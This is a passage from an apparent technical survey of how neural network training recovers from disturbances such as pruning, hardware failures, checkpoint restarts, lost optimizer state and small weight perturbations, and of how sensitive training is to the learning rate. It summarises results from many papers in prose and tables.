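The same paper notes that modern warm-started networks can generally still fit their training data but lose some of their ability to handle new examples. So they reach a target of low training loss with or without the noise. If the target is good performance on new examples, the undisturbed run stops short of it, and the noise helps the run get closer. This makes shrink-and-perturb weak evidence of robustness to damage, because it was designed to preserve most of the network's predictions and was applied because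 the run was doing badly without it.

### Pruning and retraining

Pruning is a harsher test because it permanently deletes part of the network. In the standard procedure, engineers train a network, remove the parts that seem to matter least, and then train what remains. In 2015, Han and colleagues used this procedure to remove about nine tenths of the 61 million weights in AlexNet, an image classifier, without losing accuracy.

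In 2019, Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis. They pruned trained image networks, reset the surviving weights to their values before training, and trained again. The small networks matched the full ones, but networks with the same connections and new random weights did worse. The pruned networks' performance apparently depended partly on their starting weights.

Neither result shows how much of the recovery is due to the original training. A pruned network is trained again, and perhaps any network of its size would do as well with enough training. Liu and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in 2019. A network of the same shape trained from random weights did at least as well as the pruned one when pruning had removed whole parts of the network, but it did worse on larger tasks when pruning had removed individual weights.

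Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, ran the comparison on language models. They trained a model with the architecture of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, on 200 billion tokens. They then pruned it by roughly half, to about 4.5 billion weights, and retrained it on another 50 billion tokens. For each pruning method, they also trained the pruned architecture from random weights, once on those 50 billion tokens and once on all 250 billion.

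They used six pruning methods, two of them in two versions. Some remove whole layers or channels (the separate signals that a layer carries). Others set individual weights to zero, either anywhere in a matrix or in a 2:4 pattern that keeps two of every four weights. One of these, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of the signal it receives, then removes the weights with the lowest scores.

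The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks, followed by perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles:

| Method | What it removes | From scratch, 50B tokens | Pruned, then 50B tokens | From scratch, 250B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth | Layers | 60.7% / 10.77 | 64.4% / 9.41 | 66.2% / 9.01 |
| Minitron-width | Channels | 59.9% / 11.17 | 66.3% / 9.01 | 67.5% / 8.69 |
| FLAP | Channels | 57.7% / 11.34 | 66.5% / 7.97 | 65.1% / 8.82 |
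| Sheared LLaMA | Layers, channels and attention heads | 58.4% / 11.28 | 65.9% / 8.63 | 65.3% / 8.85 |
| Wanda 2:4 | Two of every four weights | 61.5% / 10.55 | 66.7% / 9.15 | 66.2% / 8.60 |
| SparseGPT 2:4 | Two of every four weights | 62.1% / 10.54 | 66.7% / 8.90 | 67.1% / 8.65 |
| Wanda | Individual weights | 61.6% / 10.66 | 68.1% / 8.37 | 67.2% / 8.57 |
| SparseGPT | Individual weights | 61.9% / 10.47 | 67.5% / 8.44 | 66.3% / 8.59 |

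When both models were trained on 50 billion tokens, the pruned model was more accurate than the randomly initialized one in every comparison, by 3.7 to 8.8 percentage points. More training alone therefore doesn't explain its performance. The surviving weights carried over something that a randomly initialized network could not learn from the same data in the same number of steps.

With 250 billion tokens, the advantage mostly disappeared. Xu and colleagues concluded that removing individual weights still beats training from scratch, while a model trained from scratch can match or surpass one that has lost whole parts. Their results are more mixed. FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, which remove whole parts, beat the longer training from scratch on both measures, while the 2:4 version of SparseGPT, which removes individual weights, lost to it on both. The results were clearest at the extremes, where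 removing layers did worse than training from scratch and removing individual weights anywhere in the matrix did better.

Training on the same number of tokens also doesn't mean using the same amount of computing, which is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. By that measure, training the large model and then retraining the pruned one took about 60 percent more computing than training a 4.5-billion-weight model on 250 billion tokens. With the same computing, the smaller model could have trained on about 405 billion tokens, so the comparison somewhat favors the methods that remove whole parts. (The calculation doesn't apply to methods that zero individual weights, because zeroing them saves little computing on ordinary hardware.) Pruning is still worthwhile for an engineer who already has the large model and doesn't need to train it.

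The benefit also depends on how much of the network the researchers removed. It shrank at 62.5 and 75 percent, and at 81.3 percent the pruned model did about as well as a random one given the same retraining, or slightly worse. Almost nothing useful had survived at that point, so the apparent recovery was ordinary training. At 50 percent, longer retraining narrowed the pruned model's lead, but with the four methods that remove whole parts of the network, the lead lasted up to 500 billion tokens.

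These experiments measure how much survives pruning better than they measure how well training repairs the damage. The strictest control would be the undamaged parent trained on another 50 billion tokens, and neither comparison model is that. The damage was also selective, since every method tries to remove the parts that contribute least to performance. Deleting a random half would be a harder test. The network also can't return to its old weights, because the deletions are permanent. It can only reach a similar level of performance in a different form, as Flint's tree can only regrow into a different shape after someone cuts off a branch.

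### Losing a block of layers

Hardware failures are less selective. Engineers often split a large model into stages, each consisting of several consecutive layers on its own machine or group of machines. If every machine that holds a stage fails at once, the run loses those layers. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, proposed replacing them without a saved copy. Their method, CheckFree, fills the gap with a weighted average of the stages on either side:

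Wᵢ = (ωᵢ₋₁Wᵢ₋₁ + ωᵢ₊₁Wᵢ₊₁) / (ωᵢ₋₁ + ωᵢ₊₁)

Wᵢ denotes the weights of stage i, and ωᵢ the squared norm of its latest gradient. The neighbour with the larger gradient counts for more, on the reasoning that it is further from convergence and that the rebuilt stage can take over some of its computation. The rebuilt stage then continues training with a learning rate 10 percent higher than before.

The idea is plausible because each layer of a transformer adds a correction to the signal passing through it, and neighbouring layers do partly similar work. In a test on a model with 500 million weights, replacing the missing stage with random weights gave the worst results. Copying the previous stage worked much better, and averaging worked better still.

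The first and last stages have only one neighbour each. A variant called CheckFree+ prepares for their failure by swapping the order of the first two stages, and of the last two, on half of the training data, so that each stage in a pair learns to replace the other. Neither version can rebuild two adjacent stages that fail together.

Blagoev and colleagues tested models with 124 million, 500 million and 1.5 billion weights, giving each stage a 5, 10 or 16 percent chance of failing in any hour. They expect real failure rates to be much lower. At 10 percent, each stage would fail about 37 times in a 368-hour run, so the model had to recover from new damage repeatedly.

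For the 500-million-weight model, they reported how long each method took to reach a loss of 2.85 on held-out text. Dividing the total times by the time per step gives the number of steps:

| Method | 5% per hour | 10% per hour | 16% per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant computation | 10,000 steps, 420 hours | 10,000 steps, 420 hours | 10,000 steps, 420 hours |
| CheckFree | 14,500 steps, 368 hours | 16,000 steps, 406 hours | 22,000 steps, 563 hours |
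| CheckFree+ | 14,000 steps, 355 hours | 14,500 steps, 368 hours | 18,000 steps, 461 hours |
| Checkpoints | 22,000 steps, 558 hours | 24,500 steps, 622 hours | 24,800 steps, 634 hours |

In redundant computation, each machine also stores the next stage and does part of its work, so a failure loses nothing. Training progresses as much per step as in a run without failures, so redundant computation can serve as the undamaged control. Compared with it, CheckFree needed 4,500 extra steps at the lowest failure rate and 12,000 at the highest. CheckFree still finished sooner at the two lower rates because redundant computation makes every step about 65 percent longer. At the 16 percent rate, redundant computation was faster than both CheckFree and CheckFree+. Some of CheckFree+'s extra steps come from the swapping, which slows learning even when nothing fails.

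The run with checkpoints needed the most steps because it had to repeat work after each failure. It saved a copy only every 100 steps, which makes it a fairly weak baseline, but at the 10 percent failure rate CheckFree+ also beat a version that saved every 10 steps.

The 1.5-billion-weight models were compared after 30,000 training steps each. Perplexity on a standard collection of web pages was 16.07 without failures and, at the 16 percent failure rate, 17.59 with CheckFree and 17.07 with CheckFree+. These differences correspond to increases in loss of 0.09 and 0.06. On a collection of books, CheckFree+ was almost level with the undamaged run, at 13.46 against 13.32. Training can therefore keep making progress through repeated failures of this kind, but it ends with a higher loss than undamaged training. The remaining gap probably overstates the lasting effect of any one failure, because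 the runs had little time to recover from the latest ones before the test.

The averaging is a repair from outside, since gradient descent would not copy weights from one layer to another. But it is crude, and the update rule has to repair the remaining damage. CheckFree is therefore better evidence of training's own capacity for repair than a rollback to an intact checkpoint is. The convergence proof adds little to the experiments because it assumes a convex loss.

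When a failure destroys some of a model's weights, the usual practice is to return the whole model to its last checkpoint, which moves all the weights back. Engineers can instead restore only the lost weights from the checkpoint and leave the others as they are. Qiao and colleagues treated both methods as disturbances and compared their sizes. If a failure destroys a quarter of the weights, and all have changed about equally since the last checkpoint, restoring only that quarter moves the model half as far as restoring everything, because distance grows with the square root of the number of weights moved. They built a system that restores only the lost weights and gives priority to saving those that would otherwise cause the largest disturbance. It reduced the extra training iterations needed after partial failures by 78 to 95 percent across several kinds of model. The restored network mixes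 old and current weights in a combination that never occurred during training, and further training steps have to make the two fit together.

### Restarting from a complete copy

Gradient descent has nothing to repair after a restart from a complete checkpoint. Each update depends only on the weights, the optimizer state, the learning rate, the next batch of data and the state of any random number generator the program uses. If the program restores all of these, the next step is the same as it would have been without the interruption.

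The old state and the gradient fully determine the new state. In *CHECKMATE*, Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a backup system on this principle. It sends a copy of every gradient to a separate group of ordinary processors, which apply the same updates to their own copy of the model. This keeps the backup current without interrupting training.

In such cases, a failure wastes computing time but doesn't affect the finished model. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite 419 failures during the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which ran on about 16,000 processors. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, each failure would destroy an average of 15 minutes of work, or about 4,100 processor-hours, for a total of 1.7 million processor-hours over the whole run.

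Mitra (2026), in *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?*, tested the principle for computers that lose power on a known schedule, such as those on satellites that pass through the Earth's shadow. A small GPT-2-style model trained for 1,500 steps, with and without interruptions. When the program restored the full state after each gap, the final perplexity was 24.863, the same as in the uninterrupted run.

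An image classifier matched less closely, reaching 87.3 percent accuracy with interruptions and 88.1 percent without. Mitra attributes the difference to the data loader, which reshuffled the images after every interruption. Chance probably also contributed, because another set of runs with the same restart method reached 87.8 percent.

The training state also includes the position in the learning-rate schedule. In one version of the experiment, the schedule kept advancing while the computer was off, so the run resumed with too low a learning rate. An earlier draft of Mitra's paper used this version as its baseline and reported that a specialized restart method recovered 60 to 82 percent of the accuracy lost to interruptions. The method had no advantage over a baseline that paused the schedule during interruptions, so the apparent recovery came from the flawed baseline.

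A full restart is thus a repair from outside, like a rollback. It also restores any fault in the saved state, which may be why the *K2-Horizon* flagship kept spiking after it resumed from step 199,500.

### Restarting with missing or stale averages

An incomplete restart does test the update rule. Adam's two running averages take up twice as much space as the weights, so engineers sometimes save only the weights. In another version of the GPT-2 experiment, Mitra discarded both averages at every gap and raised the learning rate gradually afterwards. Final perplexity rose from 24.863 to 25.609 with frequent short gaps and to 25.211 with long ones, which are increases of about 0.03 and 0.01 in the loss. The long gaps probably did less harm because there were fewer of them. Part of the increase may come from the low learning rate after each restart rather than from the missing averages.

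Mitra tried to reduce the penalty by keeping a scaled-down copy of the average gradient. When the gaps were short, this removed about a fifth of the penalty on average, but one of the five runs did worse with the copy than without it.

The optimizer state can also be present but out of date. Kim tested this in a model with 31 million weights, using the same kind of rescaling as before. One run kept the averages from before the rescaling, which no longer suited the new weights, and after 2,500 more steps its perplexity was 0.056 higher than that of an unchanged control. In another run, Kim converted the averages correctly to the new scale, and perplexity was still 0.054 higher than the control's. The rescaling therefore caused nearly all of the harm, and the stale averages added only about 0.002.

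Stale averages do little harm in a case like this because Adam constantly replaces them, whereas the rescaled weights do not fade automatically. With β₂ at 0.95, less than 1 percent of the old average of squared gradients remains after 100 steps.

In the same model, clearing the optimizer state appeared to improve the result. An unrescaled run with fresh averages reached a perplexity of 23.27, against 23.92 for one that kept its old averages. But the run with fresh averages also started a new learning-rate schedule, while the other continued on the falling part of its old one, and Kim points out that the comparison can't separate the two effects. Kim's result doesn't contradict Mitra's, in which the optimizer state was lost many times in a short run and each reset was followed by another period of small steps.

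The largest published example is the change between training phases of the *K2-Horizon* flagship. The K2 Team kept only the weights, changed the data and raised the learning rate again from near zero. The loss jumped from 0.88 to 1.10 and still averaged 0.98 over the last 1,000 steps of the second phase.

The new data may have caused much of the jump. *K2-Horizon* reports that the new mixture contained more web text and replaced some source code with text that reasons about code. Source code is usually easier to predict than web text, so the loss could have risen even if the engineers had kept the optimizer state.

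The missing averages probably did not keep the loss high for so long. They cover at most about twenty steps, and twenty steps into the new phase the learning rate was only about 2 percent of its peak, so Adam could rebuild both averages before the weights had moved far. Most of the later fall in the loss was probably ordinary learning on the new data. Measuring the effect of discarding the averages would require training a second copy that kept them, on the same new mixture and with the same rise in the learning rate.

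## Does a disturbed run end at the same solution?

A run can regain its old loss after a disturbance and still finish with quite different weights. Researchers test for this by splitting a run into two copies, disturbing one, and comparing the finished networks. The result depends heavily on when they split the run. At the very start of training, changing a single weight can send the run to a different solution, whereas later a much larger change may not.

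### Splitting a run in two

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers up to a chosen step, made two copies of each, and finished training the copies with the images ordered and altered differently. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the error stays flat, the two networks have linear mode connectivity. Later work often measures the loss instead of the error rate, and the rise in loss along the line is called the loss barrier.

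For example, the two-weight loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2 is zero at both (2, ½) and (½, 2). At their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), the product is 1.5625 and the loss is 0.158. This is the highest loss on the straight line between them, so the barrier is 0.158. But the curved valley floor, where w₁w₂ = 1, joins the same two minima with no rise in loss. A barrier on the straight line therefore doesn't mean that every path between two minima has one. Frankle and colleagues cite earlier work that found curved low-loss paths between image networks with different starting weights, and they expected such paths between all of their own networks.

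In the experiments, only a tiny digit classifier stayed connected when the copies split at the start of training. For the larger networks, the error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing. These networks stayed connected when the copies split later. On CIFAR-10, this took 1.5 percent of training for VGG-16 and 3 percent for ResNet-20. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it took 16 percent for Inception-v3 and 20 percent for ResNet-50.

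Copies split later in training have less time to separate and usually a lower learning rate, which could explain why they are more stable. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues reset the learning-rate schedule to its beginning after each split and gave the ResNet-20 and VGG-16 copies a full-length run. The results were the same, so the copies were more stable because of the state the network had reached by the split.

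### One changed weight

In that experiment the two copies saw different data for the rest of training, so the disturbance never stopped. To test the effect of a single disturbance, Kwok and colleagues ran spawn-and-perturb experiments, in which they added noise once to one copy and then trained both on the same data. Without the noise, the two copies finished identical. The noise was either random or an extra gradient step on one batch, rescaled to the chosen size.

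The main runs trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. Changing one weight in about a million before the first step was enough to leave a barrier between the finished networks. Ordinary hardware introduces larger differences than this between repeated runs, so two runs could end up with a barrier between them without anyone disturbing them.

The sensitivity faded quickly. Disturbances 0.5 percent of the way through training, at about step 125, left much smaller barriers, even though the learning rate was still warming up to its peak. By the halfway point, only noise at around 10 percent of the starting weights' scale left a barrier. The direction of the noise hardly mattered at the start, but later an extra gradient step did more harm than random noise of the same size.

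Reordering the units of one network to match the other did not lower the barriers. The same method had reduced barriers in earlier work on networks with unrelated starting weights, so its failure here suggests that the networks had learned different functions. Finding the best order is difficult, though, and a better matching method might have succeeded. The signals inside the networks also differed, more so after earlier and larger disturbances. Averaging the outputs of two networks improved accuracy more when the networks were less similar, as expected if they made different mistakes.

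Training was more stable with a wider, shallower network or with a warm-up ten times as long. Combining the two helped further but did not remove the barriers after disturbances at the start of training. Training was less stable with Adam than with SGD. The evidence on batch size is unclear. The paper's main text reports that larger batches improved stability, but its appendix reports that they raised the barriers.

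### When the sensitive phase ends

Zhou, Yang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with noise of size 0.0000001 in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025). They compared the copies at many points during training, not only at the end. With VGG-16, a large barrier appeared only if they added the noise before about step 2,500 and compared the networks after that step. With ResNet-20, the change came between about steps 100 and 500. Tiny disturbances made before the change also led the two networks to classify many images differently.

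To see what changes at that point, Zhou and colleagues measured how a gradient step on one image alters the network's output on another. This influence, called the neural tangent kernel, changed rapidly early on, then kept changing within a narrow range of directions. Freezing the kernel partway through lowered test accuracy, and freezing it earlier generally lowered accuracy more, so the network was still learning something useful in this second phase.

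When two networks are connected, the weight matrices of corresponding layers amplify their inputs most in largely the same directions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* describes an experiment that disturbed these directions long before they had settled. As the disturbances grew, the agreement disappeared and the barriers rose. An early disturbance may therefore matter so much because it changes the main components of the weights while they are still forming.

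Two copies of a network can stay apart even when there is no loss barrier between them. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the splitting experiment with a ResNet-110 and measured both the loss and the curvature along the line between the two copies. For some of the later splits, the loss barrier had vanished but the curvature still rose along the line. The paper argues that the rise in curvature helps keep each copy in its own part of the low-loss region.

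The best controlled evidence for language models comes from changing the training data. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights for 9,536 steps. At step 200, they replaced one of the 256 text sequences in a batch, then continued on the original data. They did this 24 times across eight random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's starting weights and data order) and compared each disturbed run with an undisturbed run with the same seed.

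| Comparison of finished models | Distance between weights | Loss barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed run and its twin | 235 | 0.148 |
| Two runs with different seeds | 533 | 4.93 |

Replacing one sequence thus moved the final weights 44 percent as far as changing the seed would, but produced a barrier only 3 percent as large. Fifty steps after the replacement, the models predicted the new passage slightly better than models that had not seen it, but this advantage was no longer detectable by the end of training. The weights' distance from the twin, however, grew from about 1.4 at step 249 to 220 halfway through training, then changed little. Replacing the sequence with random characters had the same effect as replacing it with fluent prose.

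Speck and Shepard concluded that the disturbance had moved the models within their basin. This is reasonable, but a barrier of 0.148 still corresponds to a 16 percent increase in perplexity. It looks especially small because the barrier between seeds is so large, with a loss of about 8.1 in the middle of the line compared with 3.2 at the ends.

A language model's predictions can also be sensitive to small disturbances in the middle of training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps and disturbed it at ten checkpoints. Adding noise of size 0.00001 to the weights at step 2,000 changed the most likely next token in 35.7 percent of cases 200 steps later. The figure was 27 percent 1,000 steps after the disturbance, compared with 1 to 1.5 percent for disturbances at step 4,000. Disturbing either of Adam's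 running averages had about as much effect as disturbing the weights.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the image experiments, because Liu and colleagues counted changed predictions, and a tiny change can reverse the order of two almost equally likely tokens even if both networks lie in the same low-loss region. The learning rate also explains most of the pattern. Its correlation with how far the two copies' updates separated was 0.98 across the ten checkpoints. The effect was much weaker in OLMo-1B, a model with about 1.5 billion weights, where 2.3 percent of predictions had changed after 1,000 steps.

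### Is training chaotic?

Sensitivity to tiny disturbances suggests chaos, and both Kwok and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues use the word for the early phase. In the theory of dynamical systems, however, chaos usually implies that nearby paths separate exponentially. The rate of separation is the Lyapunov exponent, Λ. If Λ is positive, as Farid explains, a disturbance of size δ grows to size one in about

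log(1/δ)/Λ steps

For example, if Λ is 0.01 per step, a disturbance of 0.0001 would take about 920 steps to grow to 1, and a disturbance of 0.00000001 would take about 1,840. The smaller disturbance follows the same course about 920 steps later.

Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, and that the curves for disturbances of different sizes were nearly indistinguishable. A very short burst of exponential growth at the start might have produced the same curves, but the separation over the rest of the run needs another explanation, which Kwok and colleagues leave open.

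Exponential separation does occur under other conditions. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) describes a shallow network that learned to classify handwritten digits at a learning rate of 10, a hundred times the peak rate in the ResNet-20 runs. Copies that started 0.00000001 apart separated exponentially for about 30 passes through the data. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) also reports that small networks become chaotic over a range of learning rates. Some small networks may therefore be literally chaotic at high learning rates. For ordinary training, the evidence supports only the looser claim that the outcome is very sensitive early on, whereas on a billiard table each new collision amplifies the error.

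### Starting from a trained network

Fine-tuning, which continues training an existing network on a new task, starts well past the sensitive opening phase. It is stable for some image networks, as its late start would suggest. Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 classes, and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Noise of up to 1 percent of the starting scale left no measurable barrier.

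The weights still moved apart, by almost the same distance for small and large noise. When Kwok and colleagues disturbed the run near the start of fine-tuning, the final distance was 39.4 for noise of 0.001 percent and 40.4 for noise a thousand times larger. So even when a run stays in the same low-loss region, the size of a disturbance can be a poor predictor of how far the weights end up from where they would have been.

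Language models gave less consistent results. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of the five tasks, the longest-trained version had the largest barriers. OLMo-1B, fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, also became less stable with more pre-training. Kwok and colleagues suggest that long training may fit a model too closely to its original data and make it brittle, but they did not test this. The choice of seed also affects accuracy. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* reports a variance of 18.2 (a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points) across five fine-tuning seeds on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

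 No one seed was consistently better than the others across tasks, according to *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025).

Copies of other language models stay connected even when they learn the same behaviour in different ways. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), 11 models learned to answer in French, German or Spanish. One copy of each model learned from translated answers, and another learned to imitate the behaviour an instruction had produced. At every tested point on the line between the two copies' weights, the network kept at least 86 percent of the new behaviour, and usually 98 percent or more. This test measured behaviour rather than loss, so its results aren't directly comparable with the barriers in BERT.

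### Do runs with equal loss behave alike?

Two networks can have the same score and still give different answers. When Liu and colleagues disturbed their model at step 2,000, it changed 28 of its 200 answers on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, while its accuracy stayed at 56 percent. Each PIQA question has two options, so 14 answers must have gone from right to wrong and 14 the other way.

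Runs with different seeds usually end with very similar losses. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final losses of five runs of a 300-million-weight model had a standard deviation of about 0.008. Test scores are less consistent. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.0 to 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-weight model, though their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy varied greatly between seeds in 1.3-billion-weight models, even when every run saw the data in the same order.

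Researchers have trained several sizes of the Pythia language models with ten seeds each, which allows a closer comparison. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) found highly consistent training across fifty such runs, apart from some outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from five seeds at each size. These predictions became more alike until about step 256, while the models were learning how common each token is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as the models began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly grew more similar again, but the smallest ended about as different from each other as they had begun.

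The loss fell throughout training, even during a period when the runs were moving apart. Their predictions agreed most on common words. On rare words, their predictions were less alike at the end of training than at the start.

The differences can matter even more on unfamiliar data. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seeds. The training data were statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, and never gave the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned each network to compute angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning example used four cities, either all from the Americas or all from elsewhere, while the test examples mixed the two groups.

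Before fine-tuning, the networks' losses were all within a 5 percent band, but their best accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only two of the 27 networks with the lowest losses were among the 15 that scored at least 0.30. Performance on familiar examples did not reveal the difference either, since the median network scored 0.89 on unmixed groups but most networks did no better than chance on mixed ones.

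Yang and Park traced much of the variation to how the networks represented the cities internally. They trained two poor networks to match the internal signals of a good one, and after fine-tuning the two scored 0.28 and 0.27 on the mixed test. When they were trained to match the good network's outputs instead, they scored at chance. The internal differences therefore affected what the networks could learn next, even though their outputs were already similar.

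This task is deliberately artificial, and its range of scores may not carry over to large models. Yang and Park found a milder version of the spread in Pythia. They fine-tuned the ten seeds of the 410-million-weight model on facts about invented people, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 0.30 to 0.54 across the seeds. Copying internal signals from a strong seed to a weak one also helped, but only in the deeper layers.

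### Tree or billiard table?

If the target is one particular set of weights, training resembles Flint's billiard balls, because a tiny disturbance changes where the run ends. Even fine-tuned networks with no barrier between them finish far apart. If the target is the connected region that the undisturbed run would have reached, training resembles the billiard balls mainly in its opening phase. After that, it is more like a ball that has rolled well into one of several valleys, where a small push no longer moves it to another.

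If any network with low loss counts, training looks much more like the tree. The disturbed ResNet-20 runs reached nearly the same loss as their undisturbed copies, with a test accuracy of about 89 percent. Runs with different seeds add evidence that training reaches low loss from many starting points, which is the other half of Flint's definition. But Kwok and colleagues chose the length of training so that the disturbed networks' average loss would fall below 0.15, so their experiment shows that these networks could reach low loss but doesn't independently test whether they would do so by a fixed deadline.

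Whether training reaches its target can depend on which target is chosen. All 278 of Yang and Park's networks reached a loss within the 5 percent band. On the mixed test after fine-tuning, 62 did better than chance, 15 scored at least 0.30, and three scored at least 0.40. Anyone who picked a threshold after seeing these results could report that training always reaches its target or that it almost never does, so researchers have to choose the target beforehand.

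A target fixed in advance must still exclude untrained networks. On CIFAR-10, a loss of 0.15 easily does so. A network with that loss gives the correct class a probability of about 86 percent on a typical image, while a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30.

Researchers can also estimate how much of the space of possible weights a target fills. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a way to calculate the chance that randomly drawn weights would fall near a given trained network and share its low loss or its predictions. This covers only the region around one network, but the full target also includes that network's reordered copies and every other network with an equally low loss. The method therefore gives a minimum for the target's size, whereas Flint's definition requires a maximum.

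If none of 278 randomly initialized networks has low loss before training, the target probably fills less than about 1 percent of the distribution they came from. *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* (2021) suggests that the true share is much smaller. Its experiments restricted training to a randomly chosen slice of the full weight space. Training almost never reached the chosen loss when the slice had too few dimensions, and almost always did once the number of dimensions passed a fairly sharp threshold. If low-loss networks filled much of the space, even a slice with few dimensions would usually have contained one.

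## How narrow is the range of settings in which training works?

A badly chosen learning rate disturbs a run at every step, whereas noise added to the weights disturbs it once, and plain gradient descent cannot change the rate itself. Engineers also have to choose the batch size, the scale of the starting weights, the architecture and the length of the warm-up (the opening period in which the learning rate rises from near zero). *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) drew on a study of at least nine settings, in which the learning rate affected the results far more than any other.

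### Learning-rate sensitivity

The usual way to find the workable range is a sweep, which trains the same model several times at different learning rates. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reduced each sweep to one number. They trained transformers of up to 1.2 billion weights at seven peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, a thousandfold range, and defined learning-rate sensitivity as

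average over η of min(L(η), L₀) − L*

Here L(η) is the final loss on held-out text at learning rate η, L* is the lowest loss in the sweep, and L₀ is the loss before training. The cap at L₀ means a diverged run counts as no worse than an untrained network.

The losses below are invented to show the arithmetic. L₀ is 10.4, roughly the loss of an untrained network with the 32,101-token vocabulary that Wortsman and colleagues used.

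| Peak learning rate | Model A: final loss | Excess over best | Model B: final loss | Excess over best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 3.30 | 0.20 | 3.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 3.15 | 0.05 | 3.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.003 | 3.10 | 0 | 3.10 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 3.12 | 0.02 | 3.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.03 | 3.20 | 0.10 | 4.50 | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 3.35 | 0.25 | 7.00 | 3.90 |
| 0.3 | 3.60 | 0.50 | Diverged (10.40) | 7.30 |
| Sensitivity | | 0.16 | | 1.85 |

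The three lowest rates alone would not distinguish the two models. Each diverged run adds about 1 to the sensitivity, so this measure mostly reflects how many of the chosen rates fail, and it would change if the sweep covered a different range.

In the real sweeps, sensitivity rose with model size, and it rose faster with added layers than with added width. Halving or doubling the number of steps made little difference, as did doubling or quadrupling the batch size. At high learning rates, small models failed in the same ways as much larger ones do at ordinary rates, for example through growing attention scores. Wortsman and colleagues used the growth of those scores to predict that a larger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, then trained it and found that it did.

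### The best rate moves

A range can also shift without getting narrower. In its sweeps of dense models (those without separate experts), the K2 Team found that the best learning rate fell roughly as the inverse square root of the number of weights, N:

η_best ∝ 1/√N

A model four times as large therefore needs half the learning rate. The 0.9B model in *K2-Horizon* trained at a peak rate of 0.0008. The 32B model is about 37 times as large, so the rule gives a peak rate of 0.00013, and the model trained at 0.00015. For mixtures of experts, N counts only the weights active for each token.

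The number of experts seems to matter less. In six-layer test models with between 4 and 128 experts, the best learning rates were between about 0.003 and 0.01 and showed no trend. Batch size and training length also varied, so this evidence is fairly weak.

Longer runs need lower learning rates too. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) relies on earlier fits in which the best rate is proportional to the number of training tokens raised to the power −0.32. By that rule, training on three times as many tokens lowers the best rate by 30 percent, and ten times as many roughly halves it. The centre of the range can move while its width stays the same, so this is consistent with the finding that training length hardly affects sensitivity.

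The optimizer affects both the centre and the width of the workable range. In the same paper's small model, the best learning rate was 0.002 for AdamW and 0.004 for Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strength of each update across the different directions of a weight matrix. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) tested a range of learning rates on GPT-2 models of seven depths. Muon's best rate was nearly the same at every depth. AdamW's fell only slightly with depth, but the deeper models were unstable at 0.004, the best rate for the shallow ones.

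Other comparisons found large differences in how sensitive optimizers are to the learning rate. *Evolution of Optimization Methods* (2026) trained an image model at a tenth to ten times each optimizer's base rate. Some optimizers kept accuracy above 60 percent across that range, while those in the Adam family were much more sensitive. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), optimizers that use only the sign of each gradient became more sensitive when the language model grew from 124 to 210 million weights.

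Near the best learning rate, small errors barely raise the loss. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) fitted a parabola to the loss as a function of the logarithm of the learning rate. On such a curve, the extra loss grows with the square of the error. When the fit used five learning rates instead of eight, its estimate of the best rate was off by up to 4.1 percent, but the corresponding estimate of the lowest loss was off by only 0.04 percent.

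Random variation between runs can hide even larger errors in the learning rate. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compared rates of 0.01 and 0.015. The higher rate gave a loss 0.013 lower, but loss varied by 0.028 between seeds, so the researchers chose the lower rate as safer. An engineer's main risk is therefore reusing a setting across very different models. By the K2 rule, the best rate for one model is ten times too high for a model with a hundred times as many weights.

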